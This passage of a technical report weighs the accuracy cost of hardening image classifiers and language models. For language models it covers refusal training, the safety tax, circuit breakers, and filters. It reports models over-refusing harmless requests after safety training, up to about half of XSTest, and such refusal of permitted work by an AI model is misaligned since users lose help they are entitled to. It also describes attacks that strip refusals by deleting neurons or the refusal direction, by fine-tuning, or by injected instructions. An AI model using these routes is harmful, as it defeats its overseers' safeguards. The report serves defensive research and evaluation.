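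The newest model that Bunzel found on RobustBench dates from 2024. Anyone who wants a current picture has to add results from individual papers, whose authors choose their own baselines and often run their own attacks.

### The same network with and without hardening

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems by training the same architecture with the same recipe and changing only the hardening. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, did this with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, using five attack strengths during training. These are the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack:

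| Attack strength in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 71.3% | 41.1% | 7.1% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 75.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 26.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 68.1% | 57.0% | 31.3% |

Giving up the first 2 points of clean accuracy raises robust accuracy at 2/255 by 69 points. Later gains are much smaller for each point of clean accuracy lost. Doubling the training strength from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 4.4 points and raises robust accuracy at 8/255 by 4.5 points, but lowers robust accuracy at 2/255 by 6.1 points.

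If real attackers only make changes of up to 2/255, a model trained at 8/255 is less accurate than one trained at 2/255, both with and without an attack. The threat model therefore needs approval along with the accuracy loss, because an unrealistically strong one can lower accuracy without adding useful protection.

Absolute scores in this experiment are low. The early edition of RobustBench includes a ResNet-18 with 83.3% clean accuracy and 43.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, so Hou and Liu's recipe achieves much less robustness than is possible. Comparing rows is more informative than looking at any single row.

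The accuracy loss at 8/255 was 11.0 points on CIFAR-10, 19.8 on CIFAR-100 and 8.9 on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. In their work on sparse fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues found similar or larger losses when they hardened a pretrained vision transformer, a larger and more modern type of network. The transformer's clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10, from 86.1% to 64.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.9% to 58.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from zero to 41.2%.

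### AutoAttack and the defences that failed

A small loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile only if the defence is actually robust. Several defences in the early edition of RobustBench had clean accuracies between 89% and 94% on CIFAR-10, but four of them had robust accuracies between 0% and 1.4% under AutoAttack. The network by Mądry and colleagues had a lower clean accuracy, 87.1%, but a robust accuracy of 44.0% under the same test.

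Many such defences fail because they interfere with the attacker's search without removing the errors the attacker is looking for. A standard attack uses the network's gradient, which shows how the loss changes when each pixel changes. If a defence makes the gradient zero, random or misleading, the attack fails even though a small change to the image would still cause an error. An attacker who knows about the defence can search for that change in another way. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, list defensive distillation, feature squeezing, input denoising and randomisation among the early approaches, and attribute most of the failures to this problem.

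AutoAttack catches many of these cases because it combines gradient-based attacks with one that only queries the model, and it doesn't need tuning for each defence. The choice of test can change which model ranks higher. Under a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255, Hou and Liu's method scored 45.2% and ordinary adversarial training scored 43.1%. Under AutoAttack, their method scored 25.3% and ordinary adversarial training scored 31.3%. Hou and Liu nevertheless write that their method matches or beats the alternatives under every attack they tried.

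RobustBench can't test every defence adaptively, because adaptive attacks take a lot of work and each one is different. Its organisers instead restrict the kinds of model they accept, and they add results from stronger attacks when outsiders supply them. A good AutoAttack score is therefore decent evidence that an ordinary adversarially trained network is robust, but much weaker evidence for an unusual design.

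### Ways to lower the cost

**Changing the weight in TRADES.** Hou and Liu tested TRADES on CIFAR-10 with robustness weights of 2.0 and 0.2. The lower weight raised clean accuracy from 81.9% to 91.5% but reduced robust accuracy under the 20-step attack from 41.5% to 3.3%. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 did better than the 2.0 setting on both scores, with 84.1% clean and 43.1% robust accuracy. Training at 1/255 did better than the 0.2 setting on both, with 93.1% and 20.5%.

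In the experiments by Wang and colleagues on the vision transformer, TRADES did slightly better than ordinary adversarial training, with 86.2% clean accuracy and 41.4% under AutoAttack, against 85.0% and 41.2%. MART, a related method that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies, reached 75.9% and 44.7%. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it lost about 9 points of clean accuracy and gained less than 4 points of robustness. None of these methods reliably has the smallest loss of clean accuracy.

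**Adding data.** Adding training images has the best record of improving both clean and robust accuracy. The early edition of RobustBench lists two versions of a large CIFAR-10 network from the same 2020 paper. The version trained without extra data had 85.3% clean accuracy and 57.1% robust accuracy, and the version trained with extra data had 91.1% and 65.9%. Later developers also trained on images generated by diffusion models, so they needed fewer additional photographs. Bunzel's set contains several classifiers trained this way but doesn't isolate how much the generated images helped.

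**Mixing two classifiers.** MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one without retraining either. Its clean accuracy is 4.3 points below that of the best undefended model, the smallest such loss in the main CIFAR-10 track. The loss is only 0.1 points against Bunzel's architecture baseline, but that comparison understates the loss because the mixture already contains an undefended classifier. A fairer measure is the drop in accuracy from that classifier alone to the mixture. The operator also has to run two networks on each image.

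Robustness depends on how the networks are combined. In Hou and Liu's experiments, an ensemble with five times as many parameters as their single network reached 94.5% clean accuracy but only 20.1% robust accuracy under the 20-step attack at 8/255. One network trained for that attack achieved more than twice that robust accuracy.

**Training on more clean images.** Hou and Liu's method picks a random attack strength for each training example, and it can be set to leave the image clean more often than it picks any other strength. When they raised the share of clean examples from 20% to 50%, ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 64.5% to 68.7%, and its robust accuracy under the 20-step attack stayed at 18.0%. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, the same change raised clean accuracy by only 0.7 points and lowered robust accuracy under that attack by 4.6 points.

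Hou and Liu's network takes the expected attack strength as an input, and their headline scores apply only if that input is always correct. On CIFAR-10, the network has 93.9% clean accuracy when the input is set to no attack, but only 87.4% when it is set to an attack of 8/255. Operators don't know in advance when an attack will come, so those who want protection at all times get the lower accuracy. Hou and Liu leave unknown attack strengths to future work.

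Newer methods keep improving the balance between robustness and clean accuracy, but they still reduce clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a component that raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 5.0 points on a combined measure. Clean accuracy fell modestly, which the paper calls a common trade-off in adversarial training.

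### Fixing the acceptable loss before training

In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most 5 points, then looked for the most robust model within that limit. In most experiments, researchers harden a model first and then report what it lost.

Place-recognition models help robots and vehicles find out where they are. Such a model turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and finds the stored photograph with the closest descriptor. Kira and colleagues measured top-1 recall, the share of camera images for which that photograph shows the right place. Two current models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, kept at most 0.2% of this recall when an attacker changed pixels by no more than 1/255.

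The researchers hardened both models with two methods. The first was ordinary adversarial training adapted to rankings. The second, their own, added an anchor, which penalized the model for moving an attacked image's descriptor away from the one the original model gave the clean image. Every three passes through the training schedule, they saved a version and measured its recall on a validation set. If no version's recall stayed within 5 points of the original model's, they kept the original.

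Ordinary adversarial training never met the limit. Within the first three passes, SuperVLAD had lost 9.5 points and BoQ 6.9. With the anchor, SuperVLAD reached a robust recall (the average under attacks of 2/255 and 4/255) of 47.3% with a clean loss of 4.6 points, and BoQ reached 55.3% with a clean loss of 4.7. Ordinary adversarial training eventually reached 56.1% on SuperVLAD and 58.3% on BoQ, but it overtook the anchored method only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points, respectively.

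Someone who compared the models only on robustness would choose ordinary adversarial training and could then call its accuracy loss necessary. Setting a limit on accuracy loss in advance prevents this. The approver can reject any model that exceeds the limit, the developer can't adjust the standard to suit the result, and both already know what happens if every candidate fails.

The 5-point limit is still debatable. Kira and colleagues set it well above the variation they saw in fine-tuning without attacks and below the losses of 15 to 26 points in earlier work on robust image retrieval. A company would instead need to base its limit on how many additional wrong locations it could tolerate from its vehicles. It would also need to set a minimum level of robustness, because a model that loses 4 points but resists almost no attacks would also meet the limit.

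The limit also failed to carry over to other images. The losses on the four test sets were as follows:

| Test set | SuperVLAD, clean recall lost | BoQ, clean recall lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 1.6 points | 2.5 points |
| MSLS, cities outside the validation set | 9.4 points | 9.4 points |
| Nordland | 17.0 points | 18.8 points |
| SPED | 21.1 points | 23.6 points |

The changes of season and lighting in Nordland and SPED make their images very different from the training images. Retraining alone caused some of the loss. SuperVLAD lost 6.5 points on Nordland when the researchers fine-tuned it for equally long without attacks, so hardening accounts for about 10 of the 17 points lost. The researchers advise practitioners to measure the loss on data from their own deployment.

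The accuracy lost to hardening doesn't always grow on unfamiliar images. When Wang and colleagues tested their transformer on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy blur, noise and similar damage, the gap between the ordinary and hardened versions shrank from 11.2 points to 7.4. An approver can't predict whether the gap will grow or shrink, so an approval limit has to name the data it applies to.

The robustness that Kira and colleagues report passed some sensible checks, which they ran only on SuperVLAD. Giving the attack five times as many steps changed nothing, and a very large attack budget reduced recall to zero, as it should if the attack works. They didn't try gradient-free attacks.

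An average can hide uneven losses across classes, so the limit should also apply to each important class separately. Bunzel, Hou and Liu, and Wang and colleagues all report only overall accuracy.

### Computing time

Most of the computing time in adversarial training goes into attacking the images. A single attack step takes much less time but can fail badly. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a CIFAR-100 network trained with a one-step method had 22.7% robust accuracy at the smallest attack budget, close to the 23.8% from 10-step training. At the largest budget it had 0.0%, against 4.1% for 10-step training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. An improved one-step method from the same work reached 3.5% at the largest budget.

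Developers can also save memory by updating only part of a pretrained network. Wang and colleagues trained only the weights that mattered most under attack, which made up 3.6% of the transformer's parameters. Compared with full adversarial training, peak memory fell from 6.6 to 5.6 gibibytes and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 41.2% to 41.6%, but clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Training time hardly changed, at just under five hours on one graphics card.

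Testing also takes a long time. Kira and colleagues needed about 6.6 hours to run one 20-step attack on all of Nordland, for one model and one attack budget, so they attacked at most 1,000 images per collection. A developer with limited resources may have to choose between stronger attacks and more test images, and should note the choice in the trade-off record.

### Defences with a proof

All the robust accuracies so far were measured by attacking the models. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the model's answer. RobustBench accepts models with such defences but concentrates on robustness measured by attack, so Bunzel's averages are weak evidence of what a model loses when its defence is certified.

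Randomised smoothing is a certified method that works even for large networks. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network would give this answer on a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. Then no attacker can change the answer with a change whose ℓ2 size is below

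$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used in the previous section. Take σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. To guarantee the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 from Bunzel's table, Φ⁻¹(*p*) must be 2, so the network has to give the same answer on 97.7% of noisy copies.

The noise causes the loss in accuracy. A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness levels, which makes a small photograph very grainy, and the network never receives the clean version. Doubling the noise lowers the required agreement to 84.1% but makes each copy harder to recognise.

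The operator can't test every possible copy, so it has to estimate *p* from a sample. If all *n* sampled copies agree, the operator can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.001 raised to the power 1/*n*. For this lower bound to reach 97.7%, *n* must be about 300. Each guaranteed answer therefore takes about 300 runs of the network instead of one, and more if any copies disagree. A company might accept that much computation for a few medical scans a day but not for a video camera.

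### Models that connect images with text

CLIP is a vision-language model that converts images and written descriptions into lists of numbers that can be compared, so it can sort pictures into classes the user names at the time. Kira and colleagues describe several methods for hardening it. TeCoA trains on attacked images with their labels. FARE needs no labels and keeps the model's numbers for an attacked image close to the original model's numbers for the clean image. LORE makes that closeness an explicit constraint. Kira and colleagues took their anchor from FARE. They say that such methods preserve clean accuracy better than earlier defences for image retrieval.

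The accuracy lost to hardening is harder to state for a model like CLIP than for an ordinary classifier, because CLIP has no single task. People use it with classes and images that its developers never tested, and other systems build on its image encoder. In the place-recognition results, the anchor kept the loss below 5 points on the validation images but not on unfamiliar ones, so a small loss on the tasks a developer tests may not hold for others. A developer would have to report the accuracy gap for a range of tasks, including some not used in the hardening.

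Results from images may not carry over to text either. Hou and Liu also hardened a small language model, which sorts news articles by topic, against attacks that replace words with similar ones. Clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.1%, a much smaller loss than on most of their image collections, but accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 7.9% to only 23.3%.

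## Experiments that retrain a language model to resist attack

Retraining a language model to resist attack can leave its reasoning scores unchanged or cut them by two thirds, depending largely on the training examples. Faulty measurement probably also explains some of the variation, because refusing a maths question earns the same score as answering it wrongly.

### Refusal training

In refusal training, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model's weights until the refusal becomes the likely response. The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the example answers.

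Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers instead. For a request *x*, the developer supplies a preferred answer *y*₁, such as a refusal, and a rejected answer *y*₂, such as harmful instructions. Training then minimises

$$-\,\text{average}\ \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the original model and the rejected answer loses it.

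Neither method teaches a model where to stop refusing unless the examples include harmless requests. To check whether a model has learned this, researchers use harmless requests that look dangerous. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes XSTest, a popular test set of 250 such requests, such as how to kill a Python program. OR-Bench is a similar collection.

### The safety tax

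Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how refusal training affects these models and called the resulting loss the "safety tax".

Huang and colleagues' main model, s1.1-32B, has 32 billion parameters. Its developers made it by training an ordinary chat model on worked examples of reasoning. Huang's team fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions for five passes, and tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the refusal follows lengthy reasoning about the request.

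| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

AIME24 and MATH500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions for which an automated judge classed the model's answer as harmful.

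DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the retrained model scored lower than the chat model had before its reasoning training. SafeChain roughly halved the harmful answers and lowered the average score by only 7.1 points. The AIME24 column is weak evidence because that test has 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems.

DirectRefusal had similar effects on two other reasoning models of the same size, lowering each one's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain's effects varied more between the two. It lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost 8 points on GPQA, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

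The training itself takes little compute. DirectRefusal took about ten minutes on eight data-centre graphics cards, and SafeChain took about 50% longer because its examples are longer.

Huang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. They used plain harmful questions, so their results show how willing the model is to answer rather than how well it withstands a determined attacker. They also had no control model trained on 1,000 harmless examples in the same format, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from learning to refuse and how much from practising one-sentence reasoning.

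The usual definition of the tax has the same weakness. *SAVeR²* (2026) writes the change as

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

where *J*ᵣ is the reasoning score, θ₀ stands for the weights before safety training and θ for the weights after it. A negative result is the tax, and the definition attributes all of it to safety. Retraining alone can lower a score, as it did in the place-recognition experiments by Kira and colleagues.

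### Examples in the model's own words

SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suspected that this was why fine-tuning on them weakened the smaller DeepSeek model so little. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by asking the model they were about to harden to rewrite each example in its own words. They kept the original whenever the rewrite was too long or included comments about the rewriting. Then they fine-tuned the model as before.

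s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before retraining. Its average fell to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples and to 48.7% after training on the rewritten ones. It averaged 21.1% after training on the original R1-ACT examples and 42.3% after training on the rewritten ones. Rewriting the STAR-1 examples, which reason from written policies, raised the average only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

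Some of this recovery came with a loss of robustness. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the 7B model gave unsafe answers to 1.2% of requests after training on the original DirectRefusal examples and 8.8% after training on the rewritten ones. For the 32B model, rewriting the examples raised the reasoning average from 47.0% to 60.1%, compared with 68.4% before any safety training, but it also raised the rate of unsafe answers from 8.4% to 18.0%. Xie and colleagues call the safety of the two versions comparable, which understates the difference.

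In one experiment, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of original examples increased from 100 to 600. In a companion experiment that always used 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. Both experiments seem to include a run with 600 original examples, but accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. A difference of ten points between single runs may therefore be noise.

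Their best result came from QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Training on rewritten examples raised the 7B model's safe answers on three sets of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.7% without measurably reducing its reasoning average, which went from 57.8% to 59.2%. The rewriting may not explain the improvement, though. In the comparison run with original examples, the scores on all three sets were exactly those of the model before training, so that run apparently had no effect.

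Other work from 2026 also reports a small loss of capability. *ThinkSafe* has the model generate its own safety examples and reports a good balance between safety and capability on two families of reasoning model. *SAVeR²* selects moderately difficult examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts instead of giving it answers to copy.

*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) measures the safety of a model's reasoning separately from that of its answers, because a model can reason through harmful material and then give a safe answer. Before the paper's training method was applied, the model's reasoning was unsafe in 77.3% of cases and its answers in 53.4%. One version of the method lowered these figures to 8.0% and 1.3%. If users can read the reasoning, a developer who tests only the answers will overstate the benefit.

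### Knowledge, reasoning or willingness

A lower test score can mean that the model has forgotten facts, no longer works through problems properly, or declines to answer, and each problem has a different remedy. If the model has forgotten facts, developers need to put the missing material back into training or remove dangerous knowledge more narrowly. Training on examples in the model's own style, or making smaller changes to the weights, may preserve its reasoning. If the model declines to answer, the obvious fix is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, with proper answers.

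After DirectRefusal training, the 7B model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. Xie and colleagues found that the retrained models often repeated stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and they use this to explain why the models' answers to maths questions shared so little wording with the original model's. This suggests that the model was refusing some maths questions or stopping after one line. It seems unlikely that training on 1,000 refusals erased most of its mathematical ability. Counting the refusals among the wrong answers would show how much of the drop they explain.

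The XSTest results also point to unwillingness. The untrained 7B model refused none of the harmless requests in this test, but after training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples it refused 50.2%. Training on just ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful, raised the share of safe answers on the harmful sets from 38.3% to 88.4%, but the model then refused 56.2% of the harmless requests. After training on the whole R1-ACT set, which includes cases in which the model concludes that a request is harmless and answers it, it refused 18.8%. Teaching a model to refuse therefore takes much less data than teaching it which requests to answer.

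Multiple-choice tests can completely miss a model's unwillingness to answer. Testers often score them by checking which option the model gives the highest probability, so the model cannot refuse. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's tests of one defence, Deep Refusal, seem to show this. The hardened model scored higher than the original on two commonsense tests but refused 48% of the harmless XSTest requests.

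### Training against attacks

Adversarial training on text follows the same loop as on images, but the attack is a prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request, and the correct answer is a refusal. Finding attacks is harder because developers have to try whole words or have another model write the prompts, and both take many runs.

Xie and colleagues describe RECAP, a method that attacks a model during training by starting its reasoning with sentences that support the wrong decision, then rewards the model for recovering. They say this improves refusals of harmful questions and reduces over-refusal.

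Developers can also attack the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Like pixels, activations can change in small steps. The developer shifts them in a direction that makes a harmful answer more likely and trains the model to refuse anyway. Deep Refusal, one example of this approach, prepares a model for an attacker who deletes the "refusal direction", a pattern in the activations that tends to accompany refusals.

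Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024, also work on activations but don't specifically train the model to refuse. The developer runs the model on harmful answers and trains the weights so that the activations no longer resemble the original ones, while keeping the activations on ordinary conversations close to what they were. If a disguised prompt gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the model no longer produces the activations it needs to continue.

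Dashtbani and Dmitrienko propose a defence called Addition by Subtraction. It starts from the discovery that a few neurons do most of the work in refusing, so anyone who holds the weights can set those neurons to zero and remove the refusals. The training has four steps:

1. Find the neurons that respond most differently to pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording.
2. Switch off the most important of them.
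3. Train the model with DPO to refuse without them, switching off more as training goes on.
4. Switch all the neurons back on.

The model then has additional ways to refuse that don't depend on the original neurons. The researchers used 1,000 preference pairs about safety, 850 ordinary instructions and 150 XSTest requests.

Researchers compared Addition by Subtraction with two other defences, Deep Refusal and circuit breakers, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model with 8 billion parameters. Circuit breakers did best against ten ways of rewording 440 harmful requests, lowering the average attack success rate from 48.3% to 16.1%. They barely helped against an attack that switches off neurons. The attacked model's average harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, was 0.84 without a defence, 0.79 with circuit breakers, 0.06 with Deep Refusal and 0.03 with Addition by Subtraction. Only a company that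 publishes its model's weights has to account for the neuron attack.

The researchers also tested whether the switching-off improved on extra DPO training alone. On Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, the extra training alone lowered the harmfulness score under another neuron attack from 0.71 to 0.52. The full method lowered it to 0.23 and produced less over-refusal, 4% against 7%. Across the four models they hardened, most capability scores changed by 2 points or less. The largest losses were 3.7 points on a science test for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.2 points on a general knowledge test for a smaller Llama model.

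Training against indirect prompt injection requires different examples. The developer marks which part of the input comes from the user and which comes from a document, then plants an instruction in the document. In each DPO pair, the preferred answer does what the user asked, and the rejected answer follows the planted instruction. The side effect to watch for is a model that ignores every instruction in a document, rather than one that refuses requests. Such a model will fail when a user wants it to follow the steps in an attached recipe or work through the tasks in an email. A fair test therefore has to measure how often planted instructions succeed, how well the model handles ordinary documents, and how often it follows a document's instructions when the user has asked it to.

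### The results side by side

| Hardening | Model | Attack success | Over-refusal on XSTest | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | 60.4% → 0.8%, plain harmful questions | not measured | 63.4% → 32.5%, three reasoning tests |
| SafeChain (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | 60.4% → 30.8%, plain harmful questions | not measured | 63.4% → 56.3%, three reasoning tests |
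| DirectRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 51.2% → 1.2%, WildJailbreak | 0% → 50.2% | 57.8% → 18.5%, four reasoning tests |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 51.2% → 8.8%, WildJailbreak | – | 57.8% → 48.7%, four reasoning tests |
| Circuit breakers (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.3% → 16.1%, reworded requests | 5% → 4% | 64.9% → 63.5%, HellaSwag |
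| Deep Refusal (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.3% → 21.8%, reworded requests | 5% → 48% | 64.9% → 72.6%, HellaSwag |
| Addition by Subtraction (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.3% → 17.8%, reworded requests | 5% → 1% | 64.9% → 67.3%, HellaSwag |

Rows in the table can be compared only if they share the same model and source, so the table does not show that circuit breakers reduce capability less than refusal training does. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible ending to a short passage. This takes no long reasoning, so a defence could ruin a model's ability to do mathematics without changing its HellaSwag score.

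The baselines differ too. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, so the table omits any performance it lost in that earlier training. The s1.1 models had lost most of their refusals during reasoning training, so they had far more to regain.

Even the XSTest figures for the three Llama defences should be read with caution, because all three used XSTest requests in training. The circuit-breaker training data contained the entire set. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko held back 100 requests to test their own method, but requests from the same collection resemble each other. The improvement from 5% to 1% is also a difference of only four requests.

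### Hardening that wears off

Customers often retrain a model for their own purposes, which can undo the hardening. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and found that its refusals quickly weakened. About ten examples can also be enough to add refusals to a different model. According to earlier work cited in *RefusalGuard*, harmless training data can weaken refusals too.

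RefusalGuard is designed to preserve a model's refusals during later training. It first identifies the directions in the model's activations that are associated with refusals. It then keeps the weights frozen and learns small edits to the activations that improve performance on the customer's task. Each edit is penalized by the squared size of its component along the refusal directions, so the model learns the new task mainly through edits in other directions. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report attack success rates close to the original model's and competitive scores on the new tasks.

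RefusalGuard started with a model that already had refusals, so it measures how much capability is lost by keeping them through later training. This result doesn't show that refusals can be added without losing capability. The safety-tax experiments measure that loss.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Refusal training trains a model to judge the request, and the wording can mislead it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, give an example in which the company's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a firework compound from a distance but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same facts.

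Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests something else. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer by

$$r = h \times s$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores *h* = 1 and *s* = 0. Its reward is 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with *h* = 0.6 would earn 0.6. (These scores are invented.) The model therefore has a reason to look for the most useful safe answer, and a refusal earns little unless it also helps the user.

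OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept everything else the same. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and the safe-completion model gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. Reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

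An automated grader scored responses to about 9,000 prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests, and by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4 for malicious ones. The scale inflates that last gain because it gives a flat refusal 1 point, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3. A model can gain a point or two by declining more constructively, without doing more of what the user asked. Unsafe answers to malicious requests about wrongdoing also became slightly more common, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

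The experiment is good evidence that rewarding safe answers works better than rewarding refusals. It can't show how much safety training degrades a model overall, because both versions received some. Yuan and colleagues also measured only safety and helpfulness, so their results don't show whether safe completions reduce the loss in reasoning ability.

### Judges, prompts and fixed attacks

Most of these attack success rates depend on another language model that decides whether each answer is harmful. If the judge misses a share *m* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, then

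$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} \times (1 - m) + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times f$$

Suppose a hypothetical judge misses 20% of harmful answers and flags 5% of safe ones. If hardening lowers the true rate of harmful answers from 50% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 42.5% to 5.75%, and most of the answers still flagged are false alarms. These figures hold only if the judge makes the same errors before and after hardening, which is doubtful. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details is much harder to judge than a plain refusal, so a defence that produces such answers may look better or worse than it is.

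*RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 audits in which judges made errors when the model or the type of attack changed. It proposes a score that takes less compute and compares a model's activations with the refusal direction of a trusted model. Across 18 models, the score correlated closely (0.93) with the judged results. But the paper also calibrates the score on judged results, so the score can't correct a judge's errors.

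Results can vary widely with the test. After training on R1-ACT, the 7B model gave safe answers to 98.4% of requests on three test sets, according to the judge Llama Guard and some manual checks. On BeaverTails, a different test set with a different judge, 40.0% of its answers were harmful. A developer could accurately report either figure.

Some of the prompts also represent dangerous requests poorly. Huang and colleagues' examples of harmful questions include one that asks for the "f word" in Spanish, and their judge classed the answer as hate speech and offensive language. Refusing to answer improves the safety score, though for a language teacher it would be an over-refusal. XSTest's requests, by contrast, are so clearly harmless that a model could pass by learning a few phrases and still refuse a nurse who asks about lethal doses. Keyword matching, which Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used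 to detect refusals, also misses answers that politely avoid the question. OpenAI's test is better because it uses real ChatGPT prompts, but outsiders can't repeat it.

Most of the attacks came from fixed lists and did not adapt to the defense. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested an adaptive attacker, who switched off three times as many neurons. This raised the harmfulness score of their hardened Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.11 to 0.25, still far below the undefended model's 0.81. They excluded attackers who fine-tune the model, although anyone who can edit its neurons can also fine-tune it.

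The open models in these experiments have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger ones. On the three reasoning tests that Xie and colleagues ran on both of their models, DirectRefusal lowered the 7B model's score by 46.6 points on average and the 32B model's by 26.3, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The measurements also vary a lot between laboratories. After DirectRefusal training with nearly the same settings, s1.1-32B scored 48.8% on MATH500 in Huang and colleagues' experiment and 74.4% in Xie and colleagues', although the two groups' scores for the original model were only a point apart. Either experiment alone would give an approver a poor estimate of how much the training reduces mathematical ability.

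## Experiments on filters and system designs around language models

A filter can block harmless requests and add to the computing bill, but it can't damage a model's reasoning as refusal training sometimes does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed measurements of the harmless requests its own filters block and the computing expense they add.

### Training a classifier from written rules

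Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained safety classifiers from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with. The rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, to take an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the work. The training has four steps:

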